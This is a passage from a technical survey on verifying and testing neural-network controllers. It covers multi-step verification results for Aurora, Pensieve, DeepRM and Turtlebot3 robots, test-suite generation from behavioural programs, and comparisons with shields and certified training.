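P must also include the researchers' assumptions about the environment. In their toy example, they assume that both inputs rise by at most ½ after a positive output and otherwise fall by at most ½. Aurora reads the statistics of the last ten monitor intervals, so the next state must contain the same history shifted by one place, plus one new entry. The query doesn't simulate a link, so the new statistics can take any values that the property allows.

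A proof therefore holds for every real link, but a counterexample may contain a series of measurements that no real link would produce. The same is true of model checking with unrestricted sensor inputs.

The Turtlebot3 has no map from which to work out its next readings, so Amir's team set neighbouring distance sensors 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. When the robot turns right, each reading therefore moves to the next sensor on the left, and only one of the seven is new. The distance to the target stays the same and its direction changes by 30°. A forward step would change all seven readings in ways that depend on the shape of the obstacles, so the team's multi-step queries cover only a robot that turns on the spot, in surroundings where nothing else moves.

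### Results for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

Kazak and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 with Verily, a tool they applied to video streaming, job scheduling and congestion control. Eliyahu's team later applied whiRL to the same three tasks. They retrained Aurora with ReLU, as Kazak's team had done with Custard, and made Pensieve and DeepRM always take the highest-scoring action instead of drawing one at random. Their results therefore apply to close variants of the published controllers.

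Two sets of conditions were defined for Aurora. In *excellent conditions*, latency has stayed within 1% of its minimum for all ten intervals and no packets are missing. With *heavy loss*, latency is just as low but at most half of the packets arrive.

| What Aurora should do | Result |
|---|---|
| Not hold the same rate forever in excellent conditions | No violation in up to 10 steps |
| Eventually raise its rate in excellent conditions | Violated: it can lower its rate again and again, down to the minimum |
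| Lower its rate at once under heavy loss | Violated: it can hold its rate |
| Eventually lower its rate under heavy loss | No violation in up to 8 steps, timeout after 24 hours for 9 and 10 |

Pensieve downloads video in four-second chunks. One of its inputs is the number of chunks left, so no state repeats and a search for loops would find nothing. The team searched instead for k steps in a row without the good event. They found videos of up to 36 seconds that Pensieve streams at the lowest resolution after the first chunk, even though every chunk downloads faster than it plays. They suspect the cause is the reward, which penalises interruptions heavily and gives too little incentive to use spare capacity. They also searched for the opposite fault, high resolution on a poor connection, and found no violation in runs of up to eight steps.

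The paper reports checking four properties of DeepRM and finding violations of three. In two of these, the network picks a job to start although the cluster is full. The third violated property is either 1 or 2, but the paper contradicts itself about which of them was proved. It reports a proof of property 1, which concerns five small jobs on a half-full cluster, but then describes a proof of property 2, which concerns one large job on an empty cluster.

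A later proof is relevant to property 1. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) showed that when five identical jobs fill the queue, the network always scores "start the second job" above "wait", however full the cluster is. Such a network can't wait while small jobs could start. Yet Kazak's team had found that the released DeepRM network sometimes waits in that situation. Both results can be correct because they concern networks with different weights. A proof of this kind applies to one set of weights, so anyone who retrains the network has to run the query again.

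The same proof shows that the network never waits when the queue holds five identical jobs. If the cluster is full, it therefore always breaks the rule by picking a job that can't start. This does no harm in DeepRM as its designers describe it, because choosing a job that doesn't fit advances the clock, as waiting would.

To prove something about the whole system, the query has to include the rules as well as the network. Eliyahu's team say this is possible in principle, by adding the override rules to the conditions that link one state to the next, but they leave it to future work. It would combine the two kinds of proof. For example, a query could include Aurora's network and a rule that forces a lower rate under heavy loss, and check how they behave together over several intervals.

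### Proofs for runs of any length

In the same 2021 paper, Amir and colleagues extended whiRL with *k-induction*. For a liveness property, the tool searches for k consecutive states, starting from any state, none of which is good. If there is no such sequence, then every infinite run reaches a good state, because a run that never did would contain such a sequence.

For heavy loss, the answer was UNSAT with k = 5, after about four and a half hours. This settles the property that had timed out before and shows that Aurora can fail to lower its rate for at most four intervals in a row while heavy loss continues.

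For excellent conditions, the answer was UNSAT with k = 2 after a few seconds, meaning that Aurora never goes two intervals in a row without raising its rate. This result and the two-step violation that Eliyahu's team report in the table above can't both be true of the same network under the same conditions. Amir and colleagues write only that the older tool could not verify the property. They describe a network with a single hidden layer of 48 neurons, while the published Aurora has two layers of 32 and 16, so the two teams may have checked different networks. One of the results could also be a mistake. Until someone runs both queries on the same weights, it is best to treat this property of Aurora as unsettled.

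For Pensieve, they proved that the network avoids the highest of the six resolutions on a poor connection, assuming that each chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. This is weaker than the earlier requirement from Eliyahu's team, who counted any resolution above the lowest as a fault.

They also used the verifier to find where a property stops holding. The tool runs successive queries, halving an input or output range until the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT. They applied this to several Aurora networks, all trained on the same data until they earned about the same reward. Under heavy loss, some of the networks failed to lower their rate only if the losses had varied a lot, with the highest sending ratio in the history at least twice the lowest. For others, only the size of the ratios mattered. An engineer could not have distinguished these policies by their rewards.

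### 780 robots that had passed their tests

In the robot study, Amir and colleagues trained networks for the Turtlebot3 with DDQN, which estimates the value of each action; Reinforce, which resembles the simple method used for DeepRM; and PPO. They kept 260 networks per algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training, and checked six properties of each network. Three concern collisions with an obstacle ahead or slightly to one side, and three concern endless turning, either back and forth or in full circles of twelve turns.

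| Networks with a violation (of 260) | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Turning back and forth forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circling left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circling right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 networks, 752 had at least one possible collision, and only two passed all six checks. This is consistent with the 96% success rate, which measures how often the robot succeeds in training, while the verifier returns SAT if even one possible input leads to a violation. Some of those inputs may be very rare in practice, but the team reproduced collisions and loops on a physical robot.

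They also tried a faster search that starts from an input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score of the wrong action. This search found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found, and it can never show that there are no violations.

The two networks that passed could still drive into an obstacle. The queries counted a collision only when "forward" outscored both turns by a set margin, but the robot takes the highest-scoring action however narrow the lead. The team chose the margin so that, in a sample of ordinary decisions, the gap between the two highest scores was smaller 75% of the time. This was meant to make the comparison fair, since the three algorithms produce scores on different scales. The figures are useful for comparing the algorithms, but the true number of networks with a possible collision is at least as high as the number reported.

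The two networks also differed in how close they would drive to an obstacle. One could drive forward with an obstacle a little over 42 centimetres ahead, while the other never did so when a similar obstacle was closer than 88 centimetres. The second may fail to reach a target near a wall.

### Do networks trained with scenarios obey them?

Corsi's team used Marabou to check 120 Turtlebot3 networks against their three rules. Half had been trained with ordinary PPO, and the other half with the constrained method and all three scenarios active. Each query was limited to 36 hours and 6 gigabytes of memory.

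| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved to obey | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid back-and-forth rotation | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With scenarios | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| Avoid turns larger than 180° | Ordinary | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | With scenarios | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Avoid turning when clear | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With scenarios | 9 | 34 | 17 |

None of the ordinary networks provably obeyed any of the rules, but for each rule, more than half of the networks trained with scenarios did. This difference is far too large to be chance. The proofs are stronger evidence than the training curves because they cover situations that never came up in training.

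It also shows possible violations that don't appear in the curves. Back-and-forth turns had almost vanished by the end of training, but 22 of the 60 networks can still make one. The timeouts leave the counts for the other two rules uncertain. Between 41 and 60 networks obey the 180° rule, and between 34 and 51 obey the rule against turning when clear.

The team report each rule separately, so it is unclear how many networks obey all three. At most 34 have proofs for all three. Possibly none do, because the 113 proofs average fewer than two for each of the 60 networks.

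The team included only networks with a success rate above 85%, a sensible filter because a robot that never turns obeys all three rules. Networks trained with scenarios succeeded more often on average, so the filter probably removed more of those trained without them. The table therefore describes networks that an engineer might consider using, and the shares among all trained networks could differ.

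### Turning a scenario into a query

Two of the three rules depend on earlier moves, which the network's inputs don't record, so the chain of copies is needed to keep track of them. For example, a rule about three rate increases in a row needs three copies of Aurora, and Q is the condition that all three outputs are positive.

The robot study contains the closest model for the Turtlebot3's rules. Its back-and-forth query has two copies of the network, with "right" scoring highest in the first and "left" in the second. After these two turns the robot faces the same way as before and gets the same readings, so it will repeat the turns forever. The query doesn't need to search for left-then-right as well, because a loop that starts with that pair also contains right-then-left.

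The scenario has a different form, since it blocks right turns from the moment the robot turns left until it next moves forward. But both give the same answer on whether a network can break the rule, because only turns can occur while the block is active, so the first forbidden turn always comes directly after a turn the other way. The scenario counts some violations more than once, but this doesn't affect whether it finds any.

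The results for the 180° rule are harder to interpret. The obvious query has seven copies that all turn the same way, but the printed scenario penalises only the ninth turn. If the query had seven copies, the 41 proofs also cover the scenario, because a network that can't make seven turns in a row can't make nine. But some of the 51 violations among the ordinary networks might be runs of seven or eight turns, which the scenario permits. If the query instead used the full circle of twelve turns from the robot study, the violations would all be real, but the proofs would not rule out runs of nine to eleven turns.

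The rule against turning when the path is clear needs no memory, so one copy of the network should be enough to check it. Yet 17 of the queries for this rule timed out, while none of the two-copy queries did. The team's query was evidently harder than the rule requires, perhaps because it covered several steps.

Even a query that matches the scenario's logic covers fewer situations than the scenario does. The turning queries in the robot study require every distance reading to be at least 20 centimetres, but the scenario also applies next to a wall, where a robot has most reason to turn. The queries also assume turns of exactly 30°. If a wheel slips, the next readings are no longer a shifted copy of the last ones, and the proof doesn't cover the robot's next action. The queries also assume that the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. PPO draws actions at random during training,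 and a robot that kept doing so afterwards could break a rule that its network was proved to obey.

The extra inputs that would help the network learn these rules would also remove much of this difficulty, because each rule would then need only one copy of the network. For the back-and-forth rule, P would set the input for the last turn to "left", and Q would be the condition that "right" scores highest. Such queries run faster and need no assumptions about how the readings change between steps.

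### How far verification reaches in 2026

The controllers in this field are well below the size limit for verifying a single step. In 2021, Eliyahu's team put that limit at tens of thousands of neurons, and most of the learned computer systems they listed had between 20 and about 1,500. Verification becomes difficult when it covers more steps. In the robot study, one-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and twelve-step queries hours. Nearly three in ten of the twelve-step queries hit the 12-hour limit, although twelve copies of a 32-neuron network have only 384 neurons in total.

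The number of neurons is only part of the explanation. The query on eight copies of Pensieve, which together have about 3,000 neurons, took roughly an hour. It fixed several inputs, whereas the robot's readings could vary over almost their full range, leaving far more cases to check.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds the same divide across the field. One-step verification is the mature part, with many tools that work directly on trained policies. In the survey's comparison on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, tools based on refined range calculations were clearly faster than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Current tools might therefore be able to answer some of the robot queries that timed out in 2022.

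Researchers have made less progress on guarantees over many steps. Methods for proving these guarantees need a model of how the environment responds, and they usually calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach. The region has to be slightly too large at each step, and these errors build up until it includes dangerous states that the real system would never enter. Marzari and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step methods.

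The sensor trick for the Turtlebot3 relies on the robot turning on the spot, so that readings simply move from one sensor to the next. It doesn't work for the Turtlebot3 in *ROVER* (2025), which always drives forward at a constant speed while its network picks one of five turning speeds. *ROVER* treats the policy as a black box instead of analysing its weights.

Some newer methods map the whole region of inputs on which a network chooses a forbidden action. An override rule could use this region as its condition P. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, Marzari and colleagues report that computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds. The faster method gives only a statistical guarantee, and an override built on its map would miss about a tenth of the dangerous inputs.

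Recurrent networks remain hard to verify, because a tool that allows every combination of the values they carry from one step to the next will report violations that no real history could cause. The transformers behind recent language models are also hard to verify, because they take in histories of varying length and contain operations that can't be split into a few linear cases. Robots are moving towards such models. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that the growing complexity which makes robots useful in homes and hospitals also makes it hard to be confident in them.

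## How are rules and controllers tested?

Proofs about scenarios treat the network as a black box, and the multi-step proofs about the Turtlebot3's network assume that every turn is exactly 30°. Neither covers a slipping wheel, a late sensor reading or an engine that takes too long to pick an event. A test of the complete system does, because it includes the real wheels, sensors and delays. Such testing revealed Aurora's trouble with 1-millisecond links. But each test follows only one course of events, so testers have to choose which ones to try.

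### From a behavioural program to a test suite

A behavioural program written for testing can supply candidate tests. Its scenarios describe what users and surroundings may do, and each run is a permitted sequence of events that a tester can carry out on the real system.

*Provengo* (Bar-Sinai, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for testing websites. A tester might write one scenario for a shopper filling a cart and another for a manager editing the stock, and the tool combines them. Separate code turns each event, such as "add to cart", into clicks on the page. The tool can pick test runs at random or search for a set that scores well on a measure such as coverage.

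A small example shows why random picking may not be enough. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a vault with nine keys that opens on the combination 1-2-3-4-5. One scenario repeatedly requests all nine keys. The other waits for the combination, then requests OPEN and blocks every key. After 1-2-3-4, the engine can still pick any key. If it picks 5, OPEN becomes the only enabled event.

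The second scenario has to start again after a wrong key. If it only waited for 1, then 2, and so on, it would ignore other keys, and 1-7-2-3-4-5 would also open the vault.

There are 9⁵ = 59,049 ways to press five keys, and only one opens the vault. A tester who generated 50,000 random runs of five keys each would have a 43% chance of never opening it.

### Which sequences should a suite contain?

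Elyasaf and Farchi's team let the tester define classes of runs, where each class contains runs that seem about equally likely to reveal a certain fault. A suite *covers* the classes if it includes at least one run from every class that the program can produce. When full coverage would take too many tests, the tester can measure the

coverage ratio = (classes with a test in the suite) / (classes the program can produce).

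They compare two ways of defining the classes:

- **Events in order.** Each class is an ordered list of two or three events. A run belongs to it if those events occur in that order, with anything in between. This criterion comes from earlier work by Kuhn and Higdon.
- **Events in a row.** The events must follow each other directly.

The run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, OPEN covers 15 pairs under the first definition, including "1 before OPEN", but only 5 under the second.

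Testers can also merge classes that they expect to behave alike. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but only 26,830 if rotations and reflections count as the same game. This is risky with a neural network, which may not have learned the symmetry. Many of the Turtlebot3 networks that Amir's team trained with Reinforce could circle right forever, but very few could circle left. A tester who treated the two directions as equivalent and checked only the left could have missed most of those faults.

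To build a suite, the tool uses a genetic algorithm:

1. It runs the behavioural program 50,000 times, with random choices, to get a pool of valid tests.
2. It forms 100 random suites from the pool, each of a fixed size such as ten tests, and counts the classes each one covers.
3. It favours suites with high counts, mixes their tests to form new suites, and occasionally swaps a test for another from the pool.
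4. It repeats this for up to 300 generations, or stops earlier if the best count no longer improves.

The algorithm can select runs only from the pool, so if none of the 50,000 runs opens the vault, no suite will either, whatever the criterion. The tester would then have to make OPEN more likely, for example by adding a scenario that blocks wrong keys in some of the runs.

### Two criteria, five bugs

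Elyasaf and colleagues tried both criteria on the alternating-bit protocol, a method for sending messages over an unreliable connection. The sender repeats each message until it receives an acknowledgement carrying the right bit. They planted four bugs, each triggered by a few events in a row. They also tested Moodle, a widely used system for online courses, and found a real bug. Moodle displays an error if a student attempts a quiz after a teacher starts adding a question but before the teacher submits it.

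The table gives the probability that each method catches the bug, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The suites for the protocol had ten tests.

| Events that trigger the bug | Random | In order | In a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender gets two acknowledgements | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Receiver sends a rejection, then an acknowledgement | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Sender gets two rejections, then receiver sends an acknowledgement | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
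| Sender sends twice, then gets an acknowledgement | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Moodle: teacher starts a question, student submits, teacher submits | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

On the protocol, the events-in-order criterion was no better than chance for three of the four bugs, probably because it's too easy to satisfy. The protocol has 11 events, so there are 121 ordered pairs, and ten random tests cover about 117 of them. The algorithm raised this to nearly 121, which left little basis for choosing between suites. By contrast, the algorithm raised the count for pairs in a row from about 33 to 54.

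The planted bugs were also designed to suit the second criterion. In Moodle, where other events can come between the three that matter, the first criterion did much better. The team therefore claim only that testers benefit from being able to choose. To choose well, a tester needs some idea of what the fault will look like. For example, a robot that turns left and then right breaks its rule in two consecutive moves, but finding a job that never gets its turn requires a criterion that covers a long run.

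### When the same test passes and fails

A sequence fixes the order of events but not their exact timing. Weiss and colleagues studied a shipping-fee fault in Magento, a platform for online shops, that can occur when an item is added to a user's cart during checkout. The fault appeared in 36 of 1,000 randomly chosen tests. The researchers then ranked 10,000 generated sequences by how closely adding the item overlapped with checkout, kept 14, and ran each 64 times. The fault appeared in 369 of these 896 runs (41%). Some of the 14 sequences produced it often, and others rarely or never.

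On real hardware, sensor noise and delays change from run to run, so one successful test of a difficult situation is weak evidence that a learned controller can handle it.

### Tests for a car's charger

In a method developed by Carsten Wiecher, Joel Greenyer and colleagues, an engineer first writes a failing test for a requirement, then adds scenarios until the test passes. The scenarios form an executable model of the requirements, written in a language based on behavioural programming.

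Wiecher, Fischbach and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated and Iterative Requirements Analysis and Test Specification*, applied this at Kostal, a car-parts supplier. The function they studied locks an electric car's charging plug so that nobody can pull it out during charging. For one component, they used a language-processing tool to derive tests from the text of 79 requirements that state a cause and an effect. The tool produced 167 tests, 145 of which were also among the 204 that Kostal's engineers had written by hand. Kostal's test designers said the 22 tests that only the tool produced were correct and belonged in the suite.

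The team then ran the scenarios for the whole function together with those for the component. The higher-level test hadn't specified a signal value that the component expected, so the test failed until the team added it.

A follow-up, *Model-based Analysis and Specification of Functional Requirements and Tests* (Wiecher, Mandel and colleagues, 2022), applies the approach to a function that charges the car to a chosen level by a chosen time. *Scenarios in the loop* (2020) extends the approach from requirements to the finished system.

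None of these studies describes a learned component. The plug-lock tests also ran on the model of the requirements rather than on a physical charger, so they provide evidence only about the specification.

### The other meaning of "scenario"

In research on automated driving, a scenario in "scenario-based testing" is usually a traffic situation, such as a car cutting in ahead, that researchers set up in a simulator. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the word has no uniform definition even within that field. *SceML* (2021) proposes a language for describing traffic situations, but also cites Wiecher's method, in which scenarios are instead pieces of a specification.

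In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) use "scenario" in the driving sense. Their network chooses manoeuvres such as braking or changing lanes. They trained and tested it on recorded motorway traffic and on three artificial hazards: a car ahead that brakes, a car that cuts in and brakes, and a car that changes lanes, revealing a braking car. The table shows the percentage of the time that each of three policies reached its goal.

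| Policy | Recorded traffic | Braking car | Cut-in | Hidden car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its lane and speed | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on recordings only | 88 | 52 | 61.5 | 16 |
| Trained on recordings and artificial dangers | 82 | 94.5 | 69.5 | 75 |

These situations specify fixed paths for the other cars, regardless of what the learned car does, and don't request or block anything. The closest counterpart to an override scenario in this system is a separate shield that stops actions it classifies as too risky.

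The results still support choosing tests deliberately. A policy that never reacts succeeded in 92% of the recorded situations, so ordinary traffic is a weak test of a driver.

### Sampling or calculating?

Random runs can also estimate how likely an outcome is. Alternatively, BPpy can translate a program for a tool that calculates the exact probability. Yaacov and colleagues compared the two methods and found that, for the smaller dice and Monty Hall programs, the exact calculation finished before sampling became acceptably precise.

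Sampling did better on a grid of bits, where the program flips rows and columns and should end with equal numbers of ones and zeros. The translation has to go through every possible board, and their number doubles with each added cell. Sampling coped with grids about twice as large, but it slowed down too:

| Grid | Runs (at most an hour) | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
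| 3 × 4 | 9,999 | 0.178 | 0.004 |
| 4 × 4 | 292 | 0.209 | 0.024 |
| 4 × 5 | 7 | 0.143 | 0.167 |

For the 4 × 4 grid, the true value probably lies between 16% and 26%. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many runs. For the 4 × 5 grid, seven runs are too few to give a useful estimate.

A complete robot leaves no such choice, because nobody has an exact model of its wheels and surroundings to translate.

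### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a controller breaks a rule in a fraction p of its runs, independently each time. The probability of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean runs to make this probability at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
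|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

In another Magento experiment by Weiss's team, checkout showed an empty cart in all 100 runs when a user logged in to check out before a parallel session had finished adding an item. After the team constrained the order of these two steps, the fault did not appear in any of 200 runs. By the formula, the fault's rate under that constraint is probably below 1.5%.

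The bound applies only if the runs resemble actual use. A suite chosen for coverage deliberately contains more unusual sequences than actual use does, so it finds faults better but can't be used in this formula. For the same reason, the 41% in the shipping-fee experiment doesn't estimate how often shoppers encounter the fault.

Elyasaf and Farchi's team offer a way to use both kinds of information. They keep a separate tally of passes and failures for each class of runs. Each tally starts with one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so after n tests without a failure, the estimated failure rate for that class is 1/(n + 2). If the classes don't overlap, weighting each class's rate by how often the class occurs in practice gives an overall estimate. They restart the tallies after a bug fix, and the same should apply after retraining, which can change a network's behaviour anywhere.

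### How the learned controllers were tested

No study seems to have tested a neural controller with event sequences generated by a behavioural program. The main case studies instead relied on simulators, violation counts from training, and one physical robot.

Counting violations during training is a poor substitute for a test, because the agent is still exploring and its weights are still changing. For the rule against turns larger than 180°, Corsi and colleagues counted violations over the last 100 training episodes. Even a network with no violations in 100 test runs could have a true violation rate of about 3%. The team's averages also combine many networks, one per random seed, so a bad one could go unnoticed.

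The team's runs on a physical Turtlebot3 suggest that their simulator, built with the Unity3D game engine, was realistic. But the team doesn't report the number of runs, collisions or violations, so nobody can calculate a bound on how often the robot fails.

Tests generated from scenarios for such a robot would have to differ from those for the alternating-bit protocol. A protocol test fails if the system can't carry out the next event in the sequence, but a robot that turns left when the next event is "forward" may have done nothing wrong. The test program should therefore request only events in the robot's surroundings, such as an obstacle appearing, and wait for the robot's moves. The rule scenarios could run alongside and record every move they would have blocked.

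Some methods from outside behavioural programming search for situations in which learned controllers fail. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search for failing runs. On two standard problems, it found more faults than random testing. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates unusual situations to stress-test a trained robot controller.

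*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task. It records the states where the search had to backtrack, then tests whether the agent can escape from danger near them. The team tried this method on the video game Super Mario Bros. The method would also suit the Turtlebot3's dead ends, where one wrong turn can leave the robot with no permitted way out.

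## How do scenarios compare with other ways of constraining a controller?

Suppose a robot with the Turtlebot3's three moves must never turn left directly after turning right. A behavioural program can enforce this with one short scenario that blocks the left turn whenever the last move was a right turn. Several other methods can impose the same requirement. They differ in what an engineer has to supply and what has to keep running once the robot is in use.

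| Method | What happens to a left turn after a right turn | What the engineer supplies | Extra component at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override scenario | The engine blocks it | The rule | Yes |
| Scenario used in training | The agent pays for it | The rule and a penalty or limit | No |
| Shield | The shield blocks it, and also blocks moves that would later force a violation | The rule and a model of the surroundings | Yes |
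| Certified training | Training rewards the network for provably avoiding it over a range of inputs | The rule, as conditions on inputs and outputs | No |
| Verification-guided repair | A patch changes the controller's choice wherever analysis finds a possible violation | The rule and a model of the surroundings | No, the patch is part of the controller |

### Shields: solving the game in advance

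Engineers usually write the rules for a shield in linear temporal logic. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as ordinary true-or-false logic with added operators for time, such as X for "at the next step" and G for "always". The turning rule becomes

G(right → X ¬left),

which means that at every step, if the robot turns right, it does not turn left at the next one.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, turn such a formula into a shield as follows:

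1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state when the robot breaks the rule.
2. The engineer supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse model of which observations can follow which actions.
3. The program combines the two into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
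4. Working backwards from the error state, the program finds every position from which the environment can force a loss. The remaining positions form the winning region W.
5. In position g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where δ gives the next position.

For the turning rule alone, this produces the same behaviour as the scenario, because the robot can always drive forward or turn right again. The behaviour differs when rules interact. Suppose a robot that makes quarter turns is in a dead end, facing a wall, with the only exit on its left. It must also not drive into a wall or turn more than twice in a row.

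| Turns so far | Exit | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On the left | Hits the wall | Faces the exit | Breaks no rule |
| One right turn | Behind | Hits the wall | Breaks the turning rule | Breaks no rule |
| Two right turns | On the right | Hits the wall | Breaks two rules | Is a third turn |

Three scenarios, one per rule, would let the robot turn right twice and then deadlock. The shield's calculation starts from the bottom row, where every move breaks a rule. The middle row is also unsafe, because its only legal move leads to the bottom row. The shield therefore blocks the right turn at the start, and the robot has to turn left.

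A model checker would also find this deadlock if a scenario described the walls, but the programmer would then have to write the missing rule. Some behavioural programming tools look ahead by themselves. ScenarioTools solves a game of the same kind, and the exact methods for must-finish marks avoid events after which a task can no longer finish. Plain override scenarios lack lookahead because their engine considers only the current step.

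Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield never opens the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the full rate add 6 litres, and starting from 94 would fill the tank. A scenario that blocked opening only at 99 litres would act too late. A careful programmer could work out the 93-litre limit by hand, but this gets harder as rules accumulate. The game for this one tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

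Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave the controller at least one action, so a shield can't deadlock. They also prove that a shield blocks an action only if, under the model, a violation could follow no matter what the controller does next. Both proofs depend on the model. If the real tank fills faster than the model permits, the safety game used to build the shield counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on, so an engineer would want an alarm at that point.

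A shield can limit the learning agent's options before it chooses, as an action mask does, or correct its choice afterwards, as an override does. When the shield comes after the agent, the agent may rank actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Katz's engine uses a network's scores in much the same way, so the doubts about a network's second choice also apply to shields. Shields of this kind cover only safety properties, whereas Katz's scenarios can also enforce some liveness properties.

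### What does a shield cost?

Alshiekh's team say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the environment, which seems right. A scenario meant to prevent collisions relies on the same knowledge, but the programmer keeps it in mind instead of writing it down. The turning rule depends only on the robot's own moves, so a scenario needs no model to enforce it, and a shield needs only a trivial one.

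The model can be very coarse. In one experiment, a simulated car drives around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5°. The shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels leave it room to react. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

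However, the car's shield works with a short list of true-or-false observations. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete settings. Ordinary shield synthesis can't directly handle numerical inputs such as lidar readings. Andoni Rodríguez and César Sánchez proved that synthesis with numerical variables is possible for several classes of specification, and their method produces shields for continuous inputs.

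In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested these shields on two navigation tasks. They trained more than 250 networks per task and kept the best five. In Particle World, where an agent crosses a two-dimensional space with obstacles, none of the five collided in 100 trials, yet a verifier found a possible collision for each. In a further measurement without a shield, collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials could easily have none. With the shield, there were no collisions.

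The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it had to check all of them, and an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without it. Running these shields took most of the added computing time, since synthesis took under three seconds.

Verification-guided shielding saves time by switching the shield off where the network is provably safe:

1. A fast sampling method divides the input space into regions and estimates which are safe.
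2. Marabou checks the regions that seem safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a violation.
3. A clustering step merges the unsafe regions, of which Particle World had about 60,000 per network. Merging may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. An optional step rewrites the merged regions as a compact logical formula.
5. At runtime, the shield checks an action only if the current input lies in one of these regions.

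| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31.1–40.0 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Share of decisions the guided shield checks | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
| Slowdown with the guided shield | 13.1–21.5 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The saving is large but uneven. In Mapless Navigation, a task much like the Turtlebot3's, two of the five networks still needed the shield for more than half of their decisions. Corsi and colleagues also skipped the Marabou step in that task, so the regions found there are only probably safe. They left out the fourth step when measuring because it made the check slightly slower. Preparation took up to about two and a half hours per network in Particle World, and verification took nearly all of that time.

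The slowdowns are ratios, and a small network takes very little time to evaluate, so even a fortyfold slowdown may be harmless for a robot that decides a few times per second. It may be far too slow for a sender that adjusts its rate every few milliseconds. Katz's studies of override scenarios report no comparable figure, so it is unclear how much time scenarios would save.

The same method could speed up a behavioural program, though not by as much. For the turning rule, a verifier could find the readings at which the network might turn left after a right turn, and the engine would need to check the network's choice only at those readings. But the engine would still have to record every move, because the scenario depends on the previous one.

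### Training with certificates

Canopy uses the verifier during training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of that work, starts from Orca, a congestion controller in which a neural network corrects the standard protocol, TCP Cubic. Cubic computes a congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. The neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies the window by 2²ᵃ, so the neural network can shrink it to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold.

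They consider two properties. The *performance* property requires that the window not grow if queueing delay has been high over the last few steps (at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), and not shrink if the delay has been low over those steps (at most 0.25). The *robustness* property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier replaces the measured delays with a whole range, such as 0.75 to 1, and calculates a range that contains every window change the network could produce. The score is the share of this range that the property permits. For example, if the change lies between −6 and +2 packets and the window must not grow, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Training then maximises

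(1 − λ) · R + λ · R_verifier,

where R is Orca's ordinary reward, R_verifier is the total of these scores, and λ is 0.25 in the main experiments.

A penalty based on scenarios depends only on what the agent actually did, whereas the verifier's score also covers delays that did not occur. The network can therefore learn about situations it rarely meets, where training with scenarios was weak. One flaw in the verifier's score is that any range wholly on the wrong side gets 0, so a network that is slightly wrong everywhere scores the same as one that is badly wrong.

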